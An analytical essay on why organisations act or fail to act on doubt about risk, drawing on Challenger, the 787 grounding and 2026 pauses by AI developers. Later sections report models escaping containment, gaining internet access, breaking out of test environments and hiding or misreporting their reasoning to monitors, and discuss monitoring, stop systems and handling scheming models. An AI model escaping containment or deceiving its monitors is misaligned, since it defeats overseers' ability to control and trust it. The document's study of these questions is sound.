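James March and Zur Shapira's *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987) compares decision theory with studies of how executives think about risk. The executives responded little to estimates of probability but paid close attention to whether they were meeting important targets. If managers at the payment company think this way, a rise in the estimated chance of a backdoor from 5 to 20 percent may affect them less than news that they will miss their sales target.

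In 1992 March and Shapira proposed that managers shift their attention between the performance they aspire to and the point at which the organisation would fail. When managers focus on the target, they see a shortfall as a gap to close and take more risks, but when they focus on survival, they see it as a danger and take fewer.

*Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) suggests that managers focus on either their target or the point at which the company would fail, whichever is closer. Suppose the payment company aims for a profit of $10 million but makes only $5 million. If it has few reserves and would fail with a profit below $2 million, failure is closer than the target, so we would expect its managers to become cautious. If it could survive a loss of $20 million, the target is much closer, and we would expect them to gamble. Among companies that are behind in a race, we would therefore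 expect the well-funded ones to take the most risks.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) predict the reverse in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*. They argue that when something threatens an organisation's vital interests, its members take in less information, a few senior people take control, and everyone falls back on what they already know how to do. A company that is losing a race should therefore become less adventurous, however much money it has. Its executives might take decisions back from an AI agent. But if the company is already used to letting the agent act alone, it may keep doing so and be less likely to notice a warning.

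There is less evidence for both theories than their fame suggests. Staw and his co-authors built their argument from earlier research, and DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues were still asking researchers in *Old Habits Die Hard* (2025) to clarify which threats make organisations rigid. Audia and Greve found only six studies showing that performance below target affected how much risk firms took. In four of them, firms took more risk as performance fell, and in two they took less.

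Audia and Greve's test covered 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. They measured risk by how much each firm expanded its factories, an investment that was hard to undo if demand fell. As performance dropped further below target, small firms took less risk, while large firms took the same amount or more. This fits March and Shapira's theory better than a general threat-rigidity effect. *Aspirations or survival* (Ross, 2021) supports part of the theory with randomised experiments in which people focused on a target were more likely to choose a risky option when below it.

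But *Motivation and Ability*, a more recent paper on underperforming firms, objects that most such research does not separate a firm's wish to take risks from its ability to take them. The small shipbuilders may have wanted to gamble but lacked the money for new machinery. Giving an AI agent more permissions costs almost nothing and may save wages immediately, so a struggling payment company could afford a gamble that a struggling shipbuilder could not. Its managers might even see delegation as the safe choice because it saves cash.

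### How a known fault became acceptable

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986 because a joint in its right booster rocket failed. All seven people on board were killed. Each joint had two rubber seals called O-rings, one to hold back the hot gas and one as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that the joints did not work as designed.

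A test in 1977 showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure when they should have closed. In November 1981, on the shuttle's second flight, gas burned 0.053 inches into a ring that nobody had expected it to touch. By December 1982, NASA managers had accepted that the backup ring might not work, which meant that one failed seal could destroy the shuttle. In March 1983, NASA waived the rule requiring a backup.

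Engineers then calculated that gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so they considered the damage acceptable. But on a flight in April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row.

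In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the Presidential Commission asked one of them, Brian Russell, why he had recommended this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA's tracking system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy later called the entry an error.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Vaughan (1997) explains in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* that engineers would find damage, analyse it and decide that it was acceptable, and that decision became a precedent for accepting slightly more. Sometimes several flights came back undamaged, which suggested that the latest correction had worked. Engineers were reassured even when damage began to appear on every flight in mid-1985. They had changed a procedure to make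 sure the rings were in position and expected the change to cause more erosion, so they took the erosion as a sign that they understood the joint.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared these decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each success made the next flight seem safer. Twenty-four flights had returned safely before the Challenger disaster. By the rule of thumb for tests without a failure, that record showed only that the risk of disaster was probably below 12.5 percent per flight in similar conditions.

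### The night before the launch

The coldest of those flights had taken off on 24 January 1985, with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Soot had blown past the first ring in two joints between rocket segments, which the engineers had not seen before. When Thiokol tested the rubber later that year, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap widened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

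On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time. That evening Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference not to launch below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, admitted that he could not quantify the danger. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that such a limit might prevent a launch until April.

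Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague continued to object. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended launching.

Before earlier flights, Thiokol had to prove that its boosters were ready. Thiokol's Robert Lund told the Presidential Commission that the roles switched the night before the Challenger launch: "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work." Nobody could have proved that, since the motor had worked 24 times. If the people who want to stop must prove that they are right, an ambiguous warning can never be enough.

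The warning would have been less ambiguous if managers had used the records better. They compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals, and saw no pattern. According to the Presidential Commission, three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had damage in this kind of joint, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results, but the pattern was strong enough to justify a delay.

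The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to please a major customer, and that the most senior launch officials never heard about the engineers' objections. Vaughan disagrees about the motive and concludes that the managers made a mistake while following their usual rules. The engineers who objected had repeatedly approved flights with damaged seals, and their charts that night included data suggesting that the rings would hold at 30°F. If NASA's managers had believed that a morning launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. During Thiokol's break, the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing the people to call to cancel the launch.

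Both accounts allow for pressure from the schedule. NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would largely pay for itself, so it had to fly often. But in the Commission's account people overrode a doubt they understood, while in Vaughan's, years of precedent had left them with too little doubt. Too little doubt is harder to guard against, because nobody involved thinks they are taking an unusual risk. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA replaced managers and tightened its rules after Challenger but lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the investigation, in which Vaughan took part, echoed the earlier findings.

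### Failing with the crowd

A manager who understands a warning may still have a personal reason to ignore it. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models managers who want employers to think they are good at their jobs. Good managers tend to reach the same conclusions because they receive useful information about the same facts, while bad managers receive only noise. Nobody knows who is good, so a manager who disagrees with the others looks more likely to be bad. Copying the others can therefore be safer for a manager's career than acting on better information.

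For example, suppose a manager's reputation falls by 10 points if her AI agent fails when no competitor was using one, but by only 2 if competitors' agents fail at the same time. It falls by 3 if she holds back while competitors succeed, and rises by 3 if only she succeeds. If competitors have already delegated to the same kind of agent, joining them is better for her reputation unless the chance of failure is above 60 percent. If they have not, delegating is better only if that chance is below about 23 percent.

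Herding can thus make a whole industry reckless or keep it cautious, depending on what the first companies do. It differs from the fear of missing out in market models because the manager is protecting her career and may harm her company by doing so. Scharfstein and Stein's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often managers behave this way. But Ross Anderson observed something similar among software buyers, who chose defective products from well-known suppliers because they were unlikely to be fired for it.

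### Why a dislike of unknown odds may not stop an organisation

Individuals often react to doubt by avoiding it. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins the prize, because they dislike not knowing the odds. If they simply thought the second urn had too few red balls, they would be happy to bet on black from it.

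A manager with this preference would delegate less to AI. Suppose an engineer makes a harmful change 2 percent of the time, while an agent's rate could be anything from 0 to 4 percent, with an average of 2 percent. The expected harm is the same, but the manager would keep the engineer.

Thiokol's engineers reacted in much this way. Lund said they had been "concerned with the unknown", because they did not know how far below 53°F they could safely launch. But NASA's rules for launch decisions required numbers, not just hunches. An organisation with such rules can dismiss a doubt because nobody can measure it.

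Doubt can also disappear as it moves up an organisation. In February 1985 an 18-page analysis of the seals by Thiokol and Mulloy warned about low temperatures. For the most senior review, somebody reduced it to a one-page chart that called the risk acceptable and did not mention temperature. The chart would have given an official who disliked unknown odds no reason to object.

Even a well-informed manager may face unknown odds with both choices, whereas Ellsberg's subjects could always choose the urn with known odds. If the payment company waits, it can't tell how many customers it will lose to a competitor.

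### Warnings that did stop work

On 27 January 1986, the day before the disaster, NASA called off Challenger's launch because of high crosswinds at the Kennedy Space Center runway, where the shuttle would land if it had to turn back after take-off. The wind was therefore dangerous only if something else went wrong first. NASA still postponed the launch because it had a written crosswind limit for launches, a team responsible for applying it, and a good chance of launching the next day.

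The rules had no such limit for the temperature of the joints. They did set a minimum air temperature of 31°F, according to Mulloy's testimony to the Presidential Commission, and the air was 36°F when Challenger took off. Earlier that morning an ice inspection team had measured about 8°F on the surface of the right booster, near its base. The team did not report this, because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

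A written limit works only for dangers that somebody has foreseen. The grounding of the Boeing 787 in January 2013 shows how an organisation can stop without one. Batteries failed on two Japanese airliners within ten days, and one caught fire. Although nobody knew why, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, ordered airlines to stop flying the 787 until they could show that its batteries were safe. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep the aircraft flying. Other countries' regulators also grounded the 787, and it stayed out of service for about three months.

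The FAA had clear legal authority to stop the flights and lost no revenue while the aircraft stood idle. Two similar failures in quick succession were hard to dismiss as chance. Only one American airline, United, flew the 787, and it had just six, so the cost to the country's airlines was tolerable. Grounding a model that carried a large share of the country's passengers would have been much harder. The 787 returned to service with a redesigned battery and a steel box to contain any fire, although investigators had not established the root cause.

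Vaughan suggests a similar rule for launches, under which engineers would need numbers to go ahead but only a hunch to stop. But hunches are common. If engineers have a serious worry before one launch in five, and only one worry in 50 is justified, stopping for every worry delays 50 launches for each disaster prevented. That is worthwhile if a delay costs $1 million and a disaster costs billions, but not if the worst possible outcome is a broken page layout.

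### Predictions about delegation to AI

These findings suggest several predictions that researchers could test with companies' records of what their agents may do without approval.

The first concerns companies that fall behind their rivals. If March and Shapira are right, companies with large reserves are likely to give agents more autonomy after missing a target, and companies close to failure are not. If threat rigidity is the stronger effect, both groups are likely to move decisions to senior managers and stick to existing routines. If the companies close to failure delegate the most, that would count against both theories, or suggest that their managers see delegation mainly as a way to save money.

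Normalisation should be visible in how companies treat small violations. Suppose an agent sometimes reads files it has no reason to open, and nothing bad happens. If Vaughan's account is right, the company will come to classify this as normal, grant more exceptions and describe the problem more briefly in each report to executives. The engineers who approved the early exceptions will also find it hard to object later. If the company instead tightened the agent's access after each harmless violation, that would be evidence against Vaughan's account.

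If reputational herding matters, managers should respond more to what competitors let their agents do than to their own test results. They should also be more willing to delegate when a failure would hit many companies at once, as it would if all of them used the same model. Managers who own their companies have less need to impress an employer, so they should herd less.

Warnings will probably stop an agent more often when they cross a limit written down beforehand, when a named person can stop the work without asking permission, and when engineers can still do the agent's job. Researchers could check this against AI developers' own pauses in 2026, though there are few of them. They could test the effect of the burden of proof more directly by giving the same ambiguous test results to two groups of managers. One group would have to justify letting the agent continue, and the other would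 have to justify stopping it. If the Challenger case is a good guide, managers who have to justify stopping the agent will let it continue much more often, even if both groups think it equally likely to be unsafe.

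## What AI developers did when they doubted their own models

AI developers also deploy their own models, because their staff use them to write code and run experiments. Training can involve delegation too, since a model may practise with software tools for days without anyone approving each action. Developers see their models' faults before anyone else does, and they face some of the fiercest competition of any deployer. If competition leads any deployer to hand over autonomy despite doubts, it should do so at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public.

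### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic removed that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

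The argument depends on how rivals react. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to build the next powerful model. The risk of disaster is 5 percent if the careful one builds it and 10 percent if the careless one does, so the average risk is 7.5 percent. If the careful developer pauses and its rival carries on as before, the risk rises to 10 percent. But if the pause relieves the pressure on the rival, and the rival uses the time to reduce its own risk to 6 percent, the overall risk falls from 7.5 percent to 6 percent.

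Anthropic did not justify the change by claiming to trust its models more, so this is an unusually open case of a developer letting competition limit how it acts on its doubts. Anthropic can still pause, even though it dropped its promise to do so. Version 3.0 provides for published risk reports and outside reviews, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's list of versions shows that the company had revised the policy three more times by 26 May. Because a developer can rewrite a voluntary rule whenever it becomes inconvenient, its conduct is better evidence than its policy.

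### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company let some of its staff use a model trained to work on one task for a long time. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

After the Hugging Face intrusion, also in July, OpenAI stopped running its leading models in its research computing clusters for any work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations that summer after their models broke out of test environments.

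On 7 August OpenAI concluded that its then-unreleased model Astra might have "critical" cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines these as finding unknown security flaws and working out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the resulting slowdown perhaps the first public case of a leading developer delaying a model because of what it could do to other people's computers.

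OpenAI gave its fullest explanation on 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its models behaved as intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security standards.

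Some of this caution came from concern about misuse rather than doubt about whether the models could be trusted. A model that is very good at hacking is dangerous even if it does exactly what its user wants, because the user may be a criminal. The Hugging Face intrusion was a clearer reason for doubt, since nobody had told the agents to attack the company. OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, so we can't tell from the August pause how much doubt alone would have achieved.

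OpenAI's pause shows that a developer will slow down without waiting for its main competitor. Only days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic did move about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability, freeze the configuration of some training environments and pause non-essential training, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

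On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. It said it would release the model broadly soon but at first give only trusted testers access to its strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI changed who could use which abilities but still planned to release the model, as people who hold the third view would expect.

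### Eleven days without training

On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline gained limited internet access through a gap in its training environment. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. In August OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm was false.

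OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, in a pause it announced on 25 September. It also stopped running them with tools. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as AI developed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Customers could still use ChatGPT, and other companies could still build on OpenAI's models.

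OpenAI suspended its models' most autonomous work because it had learned that it could not contain them as well as it had thought. The models were about as useful on 21 September as on 19 September, so this is some of the best evidence that doubt reduces delegation.

The effect was temporary. OpenAI added controls at two independent points to block the route the model had used, then restarted training and internal use on 1 October. It abandoned the training run involved in the incident and planned a new one. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI models, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had evidently resumed once it had closed the known gap and strengthened its defences, though it could not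 rule out other gaps and might never have resumed if it had waited until nobody could find one.

### The rules that followed

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September while the pause was still in force, argues that developers should have to document the safety of any leading model's reinforcement learning run before continuing it. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove that the rocket would fail. Ideally the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

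By November OpenAI was training its leading models without any internet connection and had built a central system, Control Room, for stopping research work. Control Room cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down, the models' output also stops. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese account of the company's new rules.

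The faster stop matters most when many agents work together. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. If each took one action every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds and 18 million in the two and a half hours that the September run continued. A quick stop limits damage only once someone has noticed a problem, so it does little against a model that hides what it is doing.

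Monitoring also makes delegation more expensive. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. If a task is worth $110 to a company and needs $100 of computing, the company would gain by giving it to an unmonitored agent but lose by giving it to a monitored one, which would cost $120. Doubt can therefore lead companies to withhold the least valuable work from agents, even when nobody forbids delegating it.

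Doubt can also create new work for models. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the company's own containment to find weaknesses, and expects models "to soon drive most security work, including defending against other models". Like the monitoring of coding agents, this is work the company would not need to give to models if it trusted them. Delegating it also makes the company's safety depend on models that may share the faults they are looking for.

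Part of the monitoring relies on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has shown that this reasoning does not always reflect a model's real aims (Fortune, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew this and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

Both developers also gave outside evaluators access. On 15 October Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

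Outside assessors have less to lose from a pause than the company's managers do, and they have already found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. The announced terms cover what the assessors may see and publish, but not whether they may stop a training run. They can make a doubt harder for executives to ignore, but the executives still decide what to do about it.

### Claude's growing share of Anthropic's work

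Anthropic quickly delegated more work to Claude during the same months. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. In an October filing for its share sale, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

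A model that writes code may still need approval before its work is used, since an engineer may check every line. But according to the filing, each engineer also contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If that means lines of code, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute over 4,500. Reading them carefully at 400 lines an hour would take more than 11 hours. Engineers must therefore be leaving much of the checking to automated tests or other AI models.

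Claude's share of AI research and development is a better measure of autonomy. Anthropic estimates that this share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though people supervised the work. The estimate is rough because it relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. But even if the true August figure were half as high, Claude's share would have grown more than tenfold in six months.

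Anthropic removed its promise to pause at the start of those months, which also included the summer's incidents. There is no evidence that removing the promise caused the increase, because Anthropic could have given Claude this work under the old policy as long as its safeguards met the required standard. Claude also became more capable, which would have led the company to delegate more work to it regardless of what it thought of the risks.

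### Models that stay inside the company

In August Anthropic disclosed a model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and producing training data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, so the decision not to release Model 2 may have had nothing to do with doubt.

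Keeping a model internal can reduce the public's use of AI while the developer delegates more. Suppose a developer's staff would give a new model 100,000 hours of unsupervised work a day, and customers would give it another million. If the developer holds the model back and staff double their use, the model does 200,000 hours of work a day instead of 1.1 million, but it does twice as much work on the developer's own systems.

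An hour of a model's work inside its developer can be more dangerous than an hour of its work for a customer. OpenAI's staff try new models in their ordinary work before public release, when the models can reach the internet, staff messages, the company's source code and its internal infrastructure. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards the move from isolated research to this kind of use as a major change in risk. A misaligned model that helps write monitoring software or prepare training data could also affect later models, which would be much harder to undo than a mistaken refund to one customer.

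A developer has strong reasons to use a model that it can't sell. It has already paid for the training, and the model can help it build the next one. Rivals can't easily tell how strong an unreleased model is, and in some formal models of AI races, restraint appears to be harder when firms can't watch each other.

In November, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people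 monitoring them.

Some of these insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people who knew the models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

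OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more security work.

Anonymous sources can't show what share of employees hold these views, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But senior people have said similar things openly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". An insider quoted by Fortune (2026) said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If these accounts are right, doubt made staff question whether to release the models but did not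 stop the companies from using them.

### Whether catching a model is enough

In 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, warned that developers might keep using a model even with clear evidence that it had tried to escape. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* considers what a developer should do after catching its model in such an attempt. The obvious answer is to stop using the model, which sounds like a very weak demand.

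He imagined a developer whose models do most of its research. One copy tries to escape, and the developer shuts the model down while it investigates. Some people dismiss the attempt as an oddity and weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. Others point out that rivals are close behind and that the company can hardly work without the model. The developer makes some changes and puts the model back to work.

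*Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, a later post from Shlegeris's group at Redwood Research, discusses developers who knowingly deploy a "scheming" model, one that secretly works against their aims. The group thinks such a developer might at least spend a much larger share of its resources on reducing the danger.

OpenAI was more cautious in 2026 than Shlegeris feared in one respect. It halted work on its most capable models, although the September incident was weaker evidence than a deliberate escape would have been. The model was trying to answer a research question and seems to have broken its limits to do so. OpenAI never resumed that model's training.

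The rest of his argument holds up well. OpenAI soon resumed training similar models. Both companies responded to the year's incidents by spending more on safety, OpenAI through monitoring and Anthropic by reassigning engineers, and both kept using AI agents in their own research.

Stopping also set research back much less than in Shlegeris's scenario. The pauses of 2026 took place before any developer was known to depend on AI as much as the one Shlegeris described. If a developer stops using AI for 14 days and its staff can't take over the research that AI was leading, it loses about three hours of research if AI led 1 percent of the work, three and a half days if AI led 26 percent, and more than 12 days if AI led 90 percent. A warning that would have stopped work in February may therefore be too weak to stop it once the developer depends on the model.

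### How much the pauses cost

| Pause | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Code execution and internet-connected tools in research clusters | Varied with the work | Stronger isolation, approved case by case |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
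| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 11 days | New controls at two independent points and further testing |

The August and September pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 percent of a year. Neither stopped all of OpenAI's research, and the company kept selling its existing products throughout.

Rivals had a chance to benefit. Anthropic, which was courting business customers, released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models at about the time OpenAI announced the limits on Astra. But there is little sign that OpenAI fell far behind. Its *Safety* news page lists an update to two of its GPT-6 models on 7 October (six days after the second pause ended), a report on GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and a specialised cybersecurity model on 5 November. These dates don't show whether OpenAI lost any customers because of the pauses,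 or how much sooner it would have released the models without them.

In the formal models, waiting hurts a developer when an early lead lasts for years. A delay of a few weeks gives a rival little time to build such a lead, particularly if the rival is dealing with similar incidents. OpenAI had reasons to pause besides doubt. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face intrusion, and a company preparing to sell shares might lose more from another serious incident than from a short delay. The pauses therefore show that a leading developer can stop briefly to fix a specific fault without serious competitive harm. No leading developer has tested whether it could stop for a year while people work out how to make its models trustworthy.

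Developers say they would need cooperation from each other and help from governments for a longer slowdown. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow development so that safeguards could catch up. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action by the leading developers and for government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another. But competition law can make it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for Amodei's call had already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.
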